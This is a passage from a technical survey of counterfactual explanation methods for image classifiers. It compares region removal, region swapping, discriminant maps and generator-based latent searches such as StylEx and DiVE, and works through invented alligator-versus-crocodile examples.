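Freiesleben also explains why the same search produces useful answers about loan decisions but adversarial examples when applied to photographs. Training photographs fill only a tiny part of the space of possible pixel combinations, and photographs of different classes lie far apart. The nearest image that the classifier labels differently is therefore likely to fall in a region with no training examples, where the classifier's output is unreliable.

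His argument shows that the two concepts are distinct, but it doesn't separate helpful edits from useless ones. An alligator photograph with invisible changes can satisfy both definitions and still be useless as an explanation. The background-only edit from the worked example leaves an alligator with hardly any swamp, which the classifier is about to label "crocodile". Just past the boundary the label is wrong, so under a generous ε this edit is an adversarial example too. Yet it helps an engineer by showing her that the classifier relies on the background.

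Browne and Swift's emphasis on meaning works better here, because a person can see and name the missing swamp. Their claim that meaningful inputs or meaningful hidden units are necessary is harder to defend. Freiesleben cites Goyal and colleagues' region-swapping method as a case where image counterfactuals appear meaningful without either.

Ilyas and co-workers (2019), as described by Freiesleben, argue that adversarial examples arise from patterns in the training images that predict the class well but that people do not use. If they are right, an invisible adversarial edit may explain the classifier accurately but be useless to the person looking at it.

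### Classifiers that resist invisible changes

One remedy is to train the classifier so that invisible changes no longer alter its answer. Ordinary training minimises the average loss, a measure of error, over the training images. Adversarially robust training minimises the average of the worst loss that any small change can cause:

average over (x, y) of [ max over δ in Δ of L(x + δ, y) ]

Here y is the correct label, L is the loss, and Δ is the set of allowed changes, usually ones too small to see. At each step, training searches for the allowed change to an image that most increases the loss, then adjusts the network to label the altered image correctly.

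For the linear classifier above, the worst allowed change lowers the correct class's lead by 5.9. Robust training therefore has to give the images larger leads or reduce the total size of the weights, which discourages scattering small weights over every pixel. Goodfellow and colleagues observed a similar effect when they applied a simple form of this training to a network that classifies handwritten digits. Its error rate on adversarial examples fell from 89.4% to 17.9%, and its weights became more localised and easier to interpret.

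If small changes can't flip a classifier's prediction, the search has to make larger ones. In *Image Synthesis with a Single (Robust) Classifier*, Santurkar, Tsipras and colleagues (2019) showed that these larger changes also tend to look meaningful. They used gradient steps to raise a robust classifier's score for a chosen class, while keeping the image within a fixed L2 distance of its starting point. The steps added visible features of that class. With classifiers trained on pairs of categories, the same procedure turned horses into zebras and apples into oranges, without a separate generator.

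A large edit can still change parts of the picture unrelated to the animal. *Sparse Visual Counterfactual Explanations in Image Space* (Boreiko, Augustin et al., 2022) found that earlier methods of this kind made spurious changes to the background. Its method raises the probability of the foil class as far as possible within a fixed limit on the total change. It measures that change with the L1.5 distance, which lies between L1 and L2 and is calculated by raising each absolute change to the power 1.5, adding the results and taking the 1.5th root of the sum.

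In the two-feature example, the smallest L1.5 change that reaches the boundary ends at about s = 0.53 and w = 0.63. It changes the snout four times as much as the swamp, whereas the L2 solution changes the snout twice as much as the swamp and the L1 solution changes only the snout. In photographs, the method produces sparser and subtler edits that are specific to the foil class.

A robustly trained classifier can still depend on spurious cues, such as whether the background is swamp or sand, because these differences are easy to see. Some of the robust horse-and-zebra classifiers that Santurkar and colleagues trained appeared to rely on backgrounds, and the edits did not produce meaningful translations between the animals. Edits that expose this reliance can help someone inspect a classifier. Boreiko and colleagues used their counterfactuals to detect ImageNet classifiers that had learned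 spurious features from the dataset.

The main limit of this remedy is that it works only for robust classifiers. *Diffusion Visual Counterfactual Explanations* (Augustin, Boreiko and colleagues, 2022) calls this a significant restriction, because robust models were not competitive in accuracy. The robust ImageNet classifier that Santurkar and colleagues used to generate images was only 45% accurate. An engineer could replace the classifier in her wildlife camera with a robust one and get readable counterfactuals, but they would explain the replacement, not the original classifier. For an ordinary classifier, the usual alternative is to search only images that a generator can produce.

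### How researchers score counterfactuals

Augustin and colleagues require a counterfactual image to be classified as the foil class, look natural and stay close to the query image. Researchers usually report a separate score for each requirement.

The flip rate is the share of generated counterfactuals that the classifier assigns to the foil class. If a method edits 1,000 alligator photographs and the classifier labels 930 of the results "crocodile", the flip rate is 93%. The rate can fall below 100% because minimising a weighted total does not guarantee that the classification term reaches its target.

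L1 and L2 measure closeness by comparing the two images pixel by pixel. These distances can disagree with human perception, since shifting a photograph sideways by one pixel may change many pixel values even though it looks the same. LPIPS (learned perceptual image patch similarity) passes both images through a trained network and compares their internal features at several layers. Its designers fitted the weights of this comparison to people's judgements of which images look alike. A lower LPIPS means the images are more similar.

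The usual score for realism is FID, the Fréchet inception distance, which compares a whole set of generated images with a set of real ones. A network called Inception converts every image into a list of features. FID then compares the averages of those features, and how they vary together, across the two sets:

FID = ‖μ₁ − μ₂‖² + Tr(Σ₁ + Σ₂ − 2(Σ₁Σ₂)^½)

Here μ₁ and μ₂ are the average feature lists, Σ₁ and Σ₂ are the features' covariance matrices, and Tr adds up the diagonal entries of a matrix. A lower FID is better, but it doesn't show that any particular image is realistic. Invisible adversarial edits can score well because they leave the photographs almost unchanged.

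Measures of image quality can also disagree. Santurkar and colleagues compared their generated images with those from BigGAN, a leading generator at the time. Their images did better on the Inception Score (259 against 233), which rewards images that a classifier labels confidently, but much worse on FID (36.0 against 7.4). They suggest that the scoring network made unusually confident predictions on their images, which are essentially adversarial examples.

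COUT, short for counterfactual transition, measures whether the pixels that changed most are also the ones that change the classifier's answer. It starts with the query image and copies in pixels from the counterfactual in batches, beginning with those that differ most. After each batch, it records the probabilities of the fact class and the foil class. COUT is the average foil probability minus the average fact probability over this process, so it runs from −1 to 1, and higher scores are better.

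Suppose the crocodile probability is 0.1 at the start, 0.8 after half the changed pixels are in place and 0.9 at the end, and that alligator has the remaining probability. The crocodile curve averages 0.65 and the alligator curve 0.35, so COUT, the difference between them, is 0.30. If the crocodile probability were still only 0.2 at the halfway point, COUT would be −0.30, even though the classifier would give the finished counterfactual the same label with the same probability.

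## Removing, swapping and comparing regions of real photographs

Searching for changes pixel by pixel tends to produce edits that people can't see. Working with whole regions of real photographs avoids this, because a region the size of a snout is large enough to notice. A program can remove regions from the query image, replace them with regions from a photograph of the foil class, or leave both photographs intact and mark the regions that support one class over the other.

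### Removing regions until the answer changes

Vermeire and Martens (2020), in *Explainable Image Classification with Evidence Counterfactual*, search for a small set of regions whose removal changes the classifier's answer. A segmentation algorithm first divides the photograph into segments, patches of similar neighbouring pixels. The program removes each segment in turn, for instance by painting it with the photograph's average colour, and runs the classifier on the result. If no single removal changes the answer, the program takes the segment whose removal lowered the fact class's score most and tries removing a second segment along with it. It keeps extending the most promising combination until the answer changes.

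In one example, a photograph of a chihuahua had 37 segments, and painting over two of them near the nose changed the classifier's answer to "French bulldog". The eyes, which a person might have expected to matter most, are similar in the two breeds.

The result differs from a ranking of the most important segments. Vermeire and Martens compared their search with LIME and SHAP, two widely used ranking methods, on 100 photographs of cats. For each photograph, they removed as many top-ranked segments as their search had needed. Removing these segments changed the classifier's answer in only 48.7% of cases for LIME and 61.9% for SHAP.

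The basic search accepts any new class. A second version takes a foil and deletes the segments whose removal most raises the foil's score relative to the fact class's. Vermeire and Martens tried it on 2,121 misclassified images, with the correct class as the foil, and it reached the foil within 15 seconds in 86% of cases. Some of the failures were photographs of a computer mouse on a desk. In one of them, the classifier did not predict "mouse" even after the program had removed everything except the mouse.

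### What a missing snout shows

Removing the snout from a photograph of an alligator only partly answers "why alligator rather than crocodile?", because an alligator without a snout is not a crocodile. In the invented classifier with four features, the rounded snout added 2 to the alligator logit and nothing to the crocodile logit. Removing it would leave the two classes tied at 7, which would show that the snout accounted for alligator's whole lead in that photograph.

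Removing the rounded snout would not show how the classifier responds to a narrow one, because neither version of the picture contains a narrow snout. Suppose a narrow snout adds 3 to one classifier's crocodile logit and has no effect on another's. Removing the rounded snout could still have the same effect on both. The test therefore supports "because the snout is rounded" but provides no evidence for "not pointed". It also cannot show that visible lower teeth would have changed the answer, because removal adds nothing to the picture.

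Another problem is that the classifier also responds to the patch that replaces the snout. *Missingness Bias in Model Debugging* (2022) reports that convolutional networks often seem to base their answer on the pattern of blanked-out regions instead of on what remains visible. In one of its examples, reproduced in the textbook *Trustworthy Machine Learning* (2023), a network labelled a partly masked flatworm "crossword puzzle". If a grey patch over the snout changes the label from "alligator" to "crocodile", the reason could be that the patch looks like mud rather than that the snout is hidden.

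Trying several kinds of patch helps. Vermeire and Martens repeated the chihuahua search with blurring and with random pixels, and the nose remained part of the explanation each time. But each kind of patch removes different information. They expect blurring to work better when details matter than when shapes do. Blurring an alligator's snout would hide the teeth but leave much of the snout's width visible.

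Chang, Creager and colleagues (2018), in *Explaining Image Classifiers by Counterfactual Generation*, fill the gap with something plausible instead. They ask what the classifier would answer, on average, over all the ways the hidden region might have looked:

p(c | visible part) = average over plausible fillings of p(c | visible part and filling)

The program gives each pixel a probability of removal, tries many random masks, fills the gaps using a generator trained to complete pictures, and adjusts the probabilities. This takes about a minute per image on one graphics processor.

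The same procedure can look for the smallest region whose replacement most lowers the class's score, or for the smallest region that keeps the score high when the generator fills in everything else. Chang and colleagues found that the first search produced more artefacts, meaning marks that have little to do with the object. They suspect that the first search is too easy because the filling can succeed by raising the score of any of the 999 other ImageNet classes. They therefore used the second search in the rest of their experiments. It finds a region that is enough for a high "alligator" score, which may include scaly skin and other features that crocodiles share.

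Realistic fillings improved the maps. With the strongest generator, a smaller share of the marked area fell outside the box around the object than with grey, blurred or random fillings. In *Explaining image classifiers by removing input features using generative models* (2019), Agarwal and Nguyen added a similar generator to three existing explanation methods, and all three became more accurate on the paper's measures.

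Chang and colleagues acknowledge that their explanations can only be as good as the generator. But even an excellent generator could mislead. Given the rest of the alligator, it might fill the gap with another broad snout, so the alligator score would barely fall and the snout would seem unimportant. The result would correctly show how much the snout adds to what the rest of the picture reveals, but a reader could easily take it to mean that the classifier ignores snouts.

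### Swapping in parts of a crocodile

The region-swapping method of Goyal and colleagues puts something from the foil class in the gap. It edits the grid of cells that passes from the feature extractor to the decision network. For the alligator photograph, the steps are:

1. Choose a distractor image, here a photograph that the classifier already labels "African crocodile".
2. Run both photographs through the feature extractor. In VGG-16, the network Goyal and colleagues used for birds, each photograph becomes a grid of 7 by 7 cells with 512 numbers per cell.
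3. Copy one crocodile cell over one alligator cell, run the decision network on the edited grid and record the probability of "crocodile". Do this for all 49 × 49 = 2,401 pairs of cells.
4. Keep the swap that gives the highest probability. If the answer is still not "crocodile", repeat the search without the cells already edited.

The edited grid has a compact formula:

f(I*) = (1 − a) ∘ f(I) + a ∘ P f(I′)

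Here f(I) and f(I′) are the grids of the query and distractor images, written as lists of cells. The matrix P rearranges the crocodile cells, so that any of them can go in any position. The list a has a 1 for each cell to replace and a 0 for each cell to keep, and ∘ multiplies the lists cell by cell.

The ideal explanation uses the fewest swaps that change the classifier's answer to the foil. Finding it for certain is slow, because even two swaps on a 7-by-7 grid can be made in about 2.8 million ways. Choosing the best single swap each time is much faster, but it can miss a smaller set of swaps that works only in combination.

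On photographs of 200 bird species, the search needed an average of 5.3 swaps when the foil was a similar species and 7.4 when it was a random one. The published bird examples show only the first swap, which is usually not enough to change the classifier's answer. Describing such a swap as "If the snout looked like this one, it would be a crocodile" would overstate its effect, and it would be more accurate to say "it would look more like a crocodile to the classifier".

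Changing the distractor image affected the explanation less than changing the foil class. When Goyal and colleagues used a different distractor image from the same class, the search selected the same cell of the query image 78% of the time. When they changed the foil class, agreement fell to 42%, as it should for a contrastive explanation.

### One swap on the alligator photograph

Suppose the query image shows an alligator in profile on a reedy bank, and the distractor shows a crocodile on sand. The logits start at 9 for alligator, 7 for crocodile and 4 for lizard, and the lizard logit never changes. The table gives invented results for three of the 2,401 possible swaps.

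| Alligator cell → crocodile cell | Alligator logit | Crocodile logit | Crocodile probability |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| No swap | 9.0 | 7.0 | 11.8% |
| Reeds → sand | 8.7 | 7.3 | 19.6% |
| Snout → narrow snout | 8.2 | 7.9 | 42.2% |
| Snout → sand | 7.3 | 7.2 | 46.6% |

The search chooses the last swap because it gives the highest crocodile probability, although the swap works mostly by erasing the alligator's snout. The user would see a box around the snout in one photograph and a box around a patch of sand in the other. Goyal and colleagues show a similar real case, in which the search replaced a bird's head with another bird's long legs.

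Differences in pose and scale make such mismatches more likely. If the crocodile is seen from above, its cells show how wide the snout is, but that information doesn't fit anywhere in a profile view of the alligator. In a close-up, the crocodile's snout may cover a dozen cells, while a distant alligator's snout fits into one. Copying a single cell would then transfer some skin but not the narrow outline. If the crocodile's snout is under water, there is nothing useful to copy.

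The swap also takes place in the grid of features, not in the photograph. Goyal and colleagues paste the chosen regions together only to illustrate the change, and the classifier's new answer comes from the edited grid. In one of their examples, the search sensibly changed the colour of a bird's neck, but the pasted picture looked poor because the two birds were in different poses.

Goyal and colleagues call their explanations faithful by design, because they come directly from the classifier and not from a second model trained to explain it. The classifier's scores do change, but the cause is less certain. The filters in successive layers overlap, so a cell also contains information about its surroundings, and a cell from the crocodile's snout may include information about the sand around it. The edited grid may also be one that no photograph could produce.

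The method also needs photographs of the foil class. Vermeire and Martens point out that these are not always available, whereas removal needs only the query image.

### Matching body parts and using several photographs

Vandenhende, Mahajan and colleagues (2022), in *Making Heads or Tails*, changed the search so that it favours swaps between matching parts. Each swap now gets the score

log(foil probability) + λ log(match)

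The match is an estimate, between 0 and 1, of how likely the two cells are to show the same part. It comes from a second network, trained without class labels, that tends to give similar features to similar parts. The weight λ, set to 0.4, determines how much the match counts.

In the alligator example, suppose the match is 0.30 for the two snouts and 0.01 for the snout and the sand. With natural logarithms, the snout-to-snout swap scores −1.34 and the snout-to-sand swap scores −2.61. The search now chooses the narrow snout, although the sand raises the crocodile probability more.

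The classifier's own features worked badly for matching parts. A bird classifier learns to separate different kinds of beak, so its features are not similar for all beaks. In a test with one distractor image, using these features led to same-part swaps 10.1% of the time, compared with 22.0% for features from the network trained without labels.

Vandenhende and colleagues also let the search take cells from several photographs of the foil class, which makes it more likely that one of them shows the right part at a suitable angle and size. The program first compares all the cells for matching parts, then runs the decision network only on the best-matching 10% of pairs. In their tests, this cut the time per explanation from 10.8 to 1.15 seconds with little effect on quality.

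The table shows their results for VGG-16 on the bird photographs, counting every swap made until the classifier's answer changed. People had marked the position of each bird's beak, wings and other parts, so the researchers could check which parts the chosen cells contained.

| Measure | Goyal and colleagues | Vandenhende and colleagues |
|---|---:|---:|
| Chosen cells contain a marked part | 54.6% | 68.5% |
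| Both cells contain the same part | 8.3% | 35.3% |
| Average number of swaps | 5.5 | 3.9 |

Matching parts with a single distractor image raised the same-part rate from 8.3% to 22.0%, but it also raised the number of swaps from 5.5 to 6.8. Using several distractor images without matching parts cut the number of swaps to 3.5, so the shorter explanations came from having more photographs to choose from. On photographs of dogs, the full method raised the same-part rate from 3.7% to 16.4%, but the number of swaps rose slightly, from 6.3 to 6.6.

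Even with both changes, about two thirds of the bird swaps failed the same-part test. Two regions may also resemble each other without being part of the animal, as *Semantic Prioritization in Visual Counterfactual Explanations with Weighted Segmentation* (2025) points out. For example, the search may match reeds with reeds. Such a swap could be worth seeing if the classifier relies on vegetation, but it gives no information about the animals.

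Vandenhende and colleagues argue that matching does not make the explanation less faithful, because the second network never changes the classifier's predictions. But matching does affect which swaps the user sees. In the invented example, removing the rounded snout affects the classifier more than adding a narrow one, and matching hides this difference.

Adding more photographs to swap from does not help when the query image's viewpoint hides a feature. If the alligator is in profile, the best cells to swap in come from crocodiles in profile, which show the fourth lower tooth and the line of the jaw much better than the width of the snout. A swap may then support an explanation about teeth, even though the classifier would respond to snout width in a photograph taken from above.

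### Comparing the evidence for two classes

A third approach leaves the photographs unchanged and compares the evidence for each class. Wang and Vasconcelos (2020), in *SCOUT*, build what they call a discriminant map, which marks regions that are informative for one class and uninformative for the other. For each location, the program multiplies three numbers:

alligator evidence × (highest crocodile evidence anywhere − crocodile evidence here) × confidence evidence

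The first two factors come from ordinary saliency maps for the two classes. The third comes from a saliency map for the classifier's confidence and is high in regions that make the image easy to classify. Wang and Vasconcelos added it because the maps for similar classes often cover most of the animal and overlap too much to separate small details.

The program then makes a second map for a crocodile photograph with the classes reversed. The maps might mark a broad snout in the first picture and a narrow one in the second. For two species of albatross, the maps marked the throat and bill. One species has a white throat and a yellow bill, and in the other both are black.

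SCOUT is much faster than swapping because it does not have to test thousands of pairs of cells. On VGG-16, it processed about 26.5 images per second, compared with 0.02 for Goyal and colleagues' search. The gap is so large partly because this test used a 14-by-14 grid, which has 16 times as many possible pairs as a 7-by-7 grid.

Wang and Vasconcelos also found that their maps usually did better at locating the bird parts that differ between two species. This test measures agreement with bird anatomy, so an accurate map of the classifier's evidence would score badly if the classifier relied on branches. The advantage also did not hold in every later comparison. Vandenhende and colleagues tested SCOUT and Goyal and colleagues' method on a different network, ResNet-50. SCOUT's paired regions showed the same bird part 4.4% of the time, compared with 11.5% for a single swap by Goyal and colleagues'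 method.

Multiplying the maps can also hide the feature that matters most. Suppose three regions together account for all of the alligator logit of 9 and the crocodile logit of 7. The product below omits the confidence factor, which would leave a zero product at zero.

| Region | Alligator evidence | Crocodile evidence | Product | Difference |
|---|---:|---:|---:|---:|
| Snout | 5 | 3 | 0 | 2 |
| Scaly back | 3 | 3 | 0 | 0 |
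| Reeds | 1 | 1 | 2 | 0 |

The snout supplies alligator's entire lead of 2, but its product is zero because no other region has more crocodile evidence than the snout. The reeds get the highest product, although they favour neither class. Subtracting one map from the other gives the right answer here if both maps use the same scale.

*Two-Stage Holistic and Contrastive Explanation of Image Classification* (Xie, Li and colleagues, 2023) uses subtraction. Its method, contrastive whole-output explanation (CWOX), explains all of the classifier's leading answers together. A photograph may contain several objects, so the method first works out which answers are alternative labels for the same object. It does this by running the classifier on many images and grouping classes that often appear together among the top answers.

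If a heron stands beside the alligator, the top answers might be "alligator", "crocodile" and "heron". The first stage subtracts the heron map from a joint map for the two reptiles to locate the reptile. The second stage subtracts the crocodile map from the alligator map within that region and keeps only positive values. In one of the paper's examples, the first stage separated two musical instruments in a photograph. In the second stage, the bottom of one instrument's body supported "cello" over "violin", while the middle of its strings supported "violin".

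To test the maps, Xie and colleagues deleted pixels in order of importance and tracked this score:

P(class) × (1 − P(competing classes))

If the map highlights what separates the classes, the score should fall quickly as the highlighted pixels are deleted. On 10,000 ImageNet images, with ResNet-50 and Grad-CAM, the two-stage maps averaged 0.0058, where lower is better, compared with 0.0075 for separate maps for each class and 0.0077 for a SCOUT-style product of two maps. Deleting pixels creates the same kind of unnatural images as removing segments, so these results are useful but imperfect evidence that the maps show what the classifier relies on.

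The two-stage maps were also easier to tell apart. Xie and colleagues showed people two heat maps and asked which belonged to which class. Postgraduates on a machine-learning course matched 83% of the two-stage maps correctly, compared with 45% of the separate maps. *Finer-CAM* (2025) has the same aim and highlights the details that distinguish a class from similar-looking ones.

Like other heat maps, these do not show which property of the snout made the difference. SCOUT's second photograph narrows the possibilities by showing a crocodile's snout, but the snout belongs to another animal, often at another angle and in different light. To test how the classifier responds to a narrower snout, a researcher needs a picture of the same alligator in the same pose with a narrower snout, which requires generating new pixels.

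## Generating the changed image with GANs and autoencoders

A generator can create the missing picture of the same alligator with a narrower snout. It produces an image from a latent code, a compact list of numbers, and small changes to these numbers usually make small, natural-looking changes to the image. Many methods therefore search over latent codes instead of pixel values.

### Searching the latent code

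The early methods used two kinds of generator. A variational autoencoder (VAE) works like the autoencoder in Dhurandhar and colleagues' method, but its training also arranges the compressed codes smoothly, so that a code between those of two real photographs still produces something like a photograph. A generative adversarial network (GAN) trains two networks together. The discriminator learns to tell generated images from real ones, while the generator learns to produce images that the discriminator classifies as real.

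Let u be a latent code, G(u) the image that the generator makes from it, and u₀ the code that best reproduces the query image. Wachter and colleagues' formula then becomes

λ (f(G(u)) − y′)² + d(u, u₀)

The computer searches for the u that minimizes this total, and G(u) is the counterfactual. Gradient descent still works, because the computer can trace the effect of each number in the code through the generator and then through the classifier. *Latent-CF* (2020) proposes this simple search, using an autoencoder, as a baseline for more elaborate methods.

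A search over pixels can combine thousands of invisible changes, but a latent code has far fewer numbers to adjust. In *CDeepEx*, Feghahati, Shelton and colleagues used codes of 100 numbers for a GAN that draws handwritten digits. A code this short cannot describe most patterns of independent pixel changes, so the search has to work with variations the generator has learned, such as changes in shape. This makes adversarial examples less likely but does not rule them out. The image can also stop looking realistic if the search moves to a code unlike those used to train the generator.

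Feghahati and colleagues designed their search to answer "why this class and not that one?" It finds the code closest to u₀ at which the fact and foil classes are equally likely and every other class is less likely. For the alligator photograph, the last condition would keep the search from ending at "lizard". When they asked why a digit was a 4 and not a 9, the method identified the gap at the top of the 4. It also showed that a network trained to recognise hair colour was detecting eye colour.

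### A series from alligator to crocodile

The basic search returns one image, at or just past the boundary between the classes. Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2019), in *Explanation by Progressive Exaggeration*, trained a generator to produce a series of images instead. The user can raise or lower the classifier's score in steps and watch the image change.

The method divides the classifier's probability range into equal bins, for instance ten bins of width 0.1. An encoder E turns the query image x into a code, and the generator receives this code together with the number of the desired bin:

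x′ = G(E(x), bin)

Training the generator has three goals. The images should look real, so a discriminator scores them, taking the requested bin into account. The classifier should also give them the requested probability, and a loss term penalises any difference between that probability and the classifier's output. Finally, the edits should be reversible. If the user requests the photograph's own bin, the generator should return the photograph, and if the user moves an edited image back to its original bin, the edits should disappear.

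Singla and colleagues describe the method for classifiers with two classes. In the earlier example with logits of 9 and 7, comparing only alligator and crocodile gives crocodile a probability of about 12%, which falls in the second bin. A user could request the third to tenth bins and get eight more images, with crocodile the more likely class from the sixth bin on. The snout might narrow a little in every image, or the lower teeth might appear only where the label changes, and a single counterfactual would not show this difference.

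Once trained, the generator needs no new search for each photograph. Its images were also clearly better than those of *xGEMs* (2018), an earlier latent-search method that used a VAE and produced blurry images. On the CelebA collection of celebrity faces, with "smiling" as the target, progressive exaggeration had an FID of 35.8, compared with 106.3 for xGEMs. A face-recognition network matched 85.3% of the faces edited by progressive exaggeration to the original person, and none of those edited by xGEMs.

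However, *DISSECT* (2021) points out that progressive exaggeration finds only one way to change an image from one class to the other. If the snout narrows, the teeth appear and the reeds turn to sand together, the user cannot tell which of these changes affected the score.

### Training a generator to explain one classifier

StylEx, the method in *Explaining in Style* (2021), is designed to change one feature at a time. It uses StyleGAN2, a GAN that converts each latent code into a longer list of numbers called style coordinates. Earlier research had found that a single style coordinate often controls a single visible feature.

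An ordinary StyleGAN2 learns to draw realistic images, but it may neglect small details that a particular classifier depends on. StylEx therefore includes the classifier in the generator's training. An encoder turns each training photograph into a code, and the generator rebuilds the photograph from this code and the classifier's output. The networks learn by minimising the sum of four losses:

Loss = L_adv + L_reg + L_rec + L_cls

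The adversarial loss, L_adv, comes from the discriminator and favors realistic images. L_reg, a standard part of StyleGAN2 training, encourages equal steps in the code to change the image by similar amounts. The reconstruction loss, L_rec, compares the rebuilt image with the original pixel by pixel, by LPIPS, and by the codes the encoder gives them.

The classifier loss, L_cls, keeps the classifier's output the same on the reconstruction. It uses the Kullback–Leibler divergence, a measure of how far one set of probabilities departs from another:

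L_cls = Σ p′(c) log(p′(c) / p(c))

Here p(c) is the probability of class c for the original photograph, and p′(c) is its probability for the reconstruction. Suppose the classifier gives the photograph 88% for alligator and 12% for crocodile, but gives the reconstruction 60% and 40%. The loss L_cls is then about 0.25, and it falls to zero when the two outputs match. Exposed teeth cover so few pixels that leaving them out barely affects the pixel comparison, but L_cls penalises the omission if the classifier relies on them.

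The reconstruction can produce the same classifier output as the original image without containing the same evidence. For example, the generator could omit the teeth and make the snout slightly narrower. If the two changes cancel out in the classifier's output, L_cls is still zero.

### Finding the coordinates that move the classifier

Most style coordinates have little effect on the classifier. StylEx uses a procedure called AttFind to pick out the few that matter. With "crocodile" as the foil class, it works as follows:

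1. Collect photographs that the classifier does not label "crocodile".
2. For each photograph, raise and lower each style coordinate in turn, generate the new image and record the change in the crocodile logit.
3. Average these changes over the photographs, ignoring any coordinate that raises the average logit in both directions.
4. Select the coordinate and direction with the largest average increase.
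5. Set aside the photographs in which this change raised the logit by more than a chosen threshold, and repeat the process with the rest.

The procedure stops when no photographs remain or when it has found enough coordinates. For the alligator and crocodile pair, recording the change in the crocodile logit minus the alligator logit would be better, because the effects of shared features such as scaly skin would cancel.

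The invented numbers below show how much each of three coordinates raises crocodile's score relative to alligator's.

| Alligator photograph | Narrower snout | Visible lower teeth | Sand instead of reeds |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
| Seen from above | 2.6 | 0.1 | 0.4 |
| In profile | 0.5 | 2.4 | 0.3 |
| Snout under water | 0.2 | 0.0 | 1.9 |
| **Average** | **1.10** | **0.83** | **0.87** |

AttFind selects the snout first. With a threshold of 1.5, it then sets aside the photograph taken from above. Over the remaining two photographs, the teeth average 1.2 and the sand averages 1.1, so AttFind selects the teeth next, although the sand had the higher average over all three. Setting photographs aside helps the list cover different kinds of photograph.

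The coordinates are unlabeled, so someone has to compare the images before and after each change to decide what a coordinate means, such as "narrower snout". People in the StylEx user studies could generally do this.

To explain a single photograph, StylEx can rank the selected coordinates by how much each one alone affects the classifier's output. It can also combine them, adding the most influential remaining coordinate at each step until the label changes. In one example, three changes to a picture of a diseased leaf each had a small effect, but together they changed the classifier's answer from "sick" to "healthy".

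The researchers then measured how often changing up to ten coordinates flipped the prediction, using 1,000 random images for each classifier. They compared StylEx with a version that also used AttFind but trained the generator without the classifier.

| Classifier | Flipped, generator trained without classifier | Flipped, StylEx |
|---|---:|---:|
| Perceived age | 93.0% | 93.9% |
| Perceived gender | 82.7% | 83.2% |
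| Healthy or sick leaves | 58.2% | 91.2% |
| Species of wild cat | 18.9% | 66.7% |
| Cat or dog | 15.7% | 25.0% |

Including the classifier made little difference for human faces but a large one for leaves and wild cats. For retinal scans, it raised the rate from 0% to 100%. The researchers attribute the gains on leaves and retinas to subtle, localised features that an ordinary GAN is likely to miss.

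The rate for cats and dogs is low for a different reason. The two animals differ in so many ways that changing ten coordinates is usually not enough to flip the classifier's answer, and it took 40 to flip it for 94% of the images. A list of 40 changes would be hard to use as an explanation. Alligators and crocodiles look more alike than cats and dogs do, so the wild-cat result is probably a better guide to how StylEx would do on them. But the cat and dog images were close-ups of faces, and whole reptiles in varied poses, partly hidden by water or reeds, would be harder for a generator to reproduce.

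*Explaining in Style* also stresses that its edits show what changes the classifier's output, which may reflect biases in the training data.

### Several counterfactuals of one photograph

As Wachter and colleagues warned, a counterfactual that leaves a feature unchanged does not show that the feature was irrelevant. Feghahati and colleagues note that a sensible-looking change does not rule out other, less desirable changes that would have the same effect.

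Rodríguez, Caccia and colleagues (2021), in *Beyond Trivial Counterfactual Explanations with Diverse Valuable Explanations*, address this with a method called DiVE, which searches for several counterfactuals at once. It starts from the photograph's latent code and looks for n different changes to it, ε₁ to εₙ, that minimise

Σ L_CF(εᵢ) + λ Σ L_prox(εᵢ) + α L_div

L_CF falls as each edited image approaches the desired classifier output. L_prox keeps each image close to the original and each change to the code small and sparse. The diversity loss, L_div, penalises changes that point in similar directions:

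L_div = √( Σ cos²(εᵢ, εⱼ) )

The sum runs over every pair of different changes. The cosine is 1 when two changes point the same way and 0 when they are at right angles. Because the formula squares the cosine, changes in opposite directions count as similar too.

The earlier classifier measured only snout breadth and swamp. Changing either the snout or the background alone reaches the boundary, and the cosine between these two changes is 0. The shortest straight-line change alters both features, and its cosine with the snout-only change is about 0.89. A search that strongly favours diversity would therefore choose the two single-feature changes. The user would see one alligator with a narrower snout and another with less swamp. They would learn that the classifier depends on both features, so "because the snout is rounded" is a true but incomplete explanation.

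Recent research still looks for distinct counterfactuals. *Towards Desiderata-Driven Design of Visual Counterfactual Explainers* (2025) gives an example in which a classifier changed its answer from "blond" to "non-blond" when the hair became darker, and also when the person gained a beard.

Rodríguez and colleagues call a counterfactual trivial if it changes the attribute that the classifier is supposed to detect, such as adding a smile to change a smile classifier's answer. By this definition, narrowing the snout is trivial if it makes the animal look like a real crocodile. Replacing reeds with sand is non-trivial because the animal is still plainly an alligator. An engineer looking for faults needs the non-trivial edit, but the trivial one may suit a visitor better.

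To find more non-trivial edits, one version of DiVE estimates how strongly each latent coordinate influences the classifier. It groups coordinates that act together and restricts each edit to one group, so the most influential features cannot dominate every explanation. For a classifier that predicts whether a face looks young, this version produced non-trivial explanations 51.1% of the time, compared with 43.5% for basic DiVE and 5.1% for progressive exaggeration. A separate network, used in place of human judges, classified whether the edited face still looked young or old.

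Even several counterfactuals can understate a classifier's bias. Rodríguez and colleagues followed a test by Singla and colleagues and trained a smile classifier on photographs in which the men smiled and the women did not. They estimated from the classifier's behaviour that 75% of the edits towards "smiling" should change the person's apparent gender. The edits made by progressive exaggeration changed it in 12% of cases, and those made by DiVE in 22%.

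### Lost details and entangled coordinates

Progressive exaggeration and StylEx both train a generator for the particular classifier they explain, so an engineer who updates her wildlife-camera classifier would have to retrain the generator. With plain latent search, one generator can serve several classifiers of the same kind of image. *Explaining Image Classifiers Using Contrastive Counterfactuals in Generative Latent Spaces* (Alipour, Lahiri and colleagues, 2022) uses existing generators without retraining them, and these need not have been trained on the same data as the classifier. But this approach still needs a good generator for the subject, and much of the early research used digits and faces, which vary less than wildlife photographs.

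Generators also lose details when they reconstruct a photograph. In *Explaining the Black-box Smoothly*, Singla, Pollack and colleagues (2021) warn that a GAN with an encoder may ignore small or uncommon details. They added loss terms to preserve objects such as pacemakers in chest X-rays. In a photograph of an alligator, the teeth could disappear before the search begins. Suppose the alligator score minus the crocodile score is 2.0 for the original photograph, 1.3 for the reconstruction and −0.1 for the counterfactual. A third of the total change then comes from poor reconstruction, not the edit. Comparing the counterfactual with the reconstruction instead of the original avoids attributing that third to the edit.

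Feghahati and colleagues restore the lost detail by adding the reconstruction error back to every image:

x′ = G(u) + (x − G(u₀))

When u equals u₀, this returns the original photograph exactly. But the restored detail stays in its original position, so a narrowed snout could keep faint traces of its old outline.

A more serious problem for explanation is that one coordinate may be entangled, meaning that it controls several features. For example, the same coordinate may narrow the snout and expose the teeth. AttFind measures only the combined effect, so a coordinate that people name "narrower snout" might flip the prediction only because it exposes the teeth.

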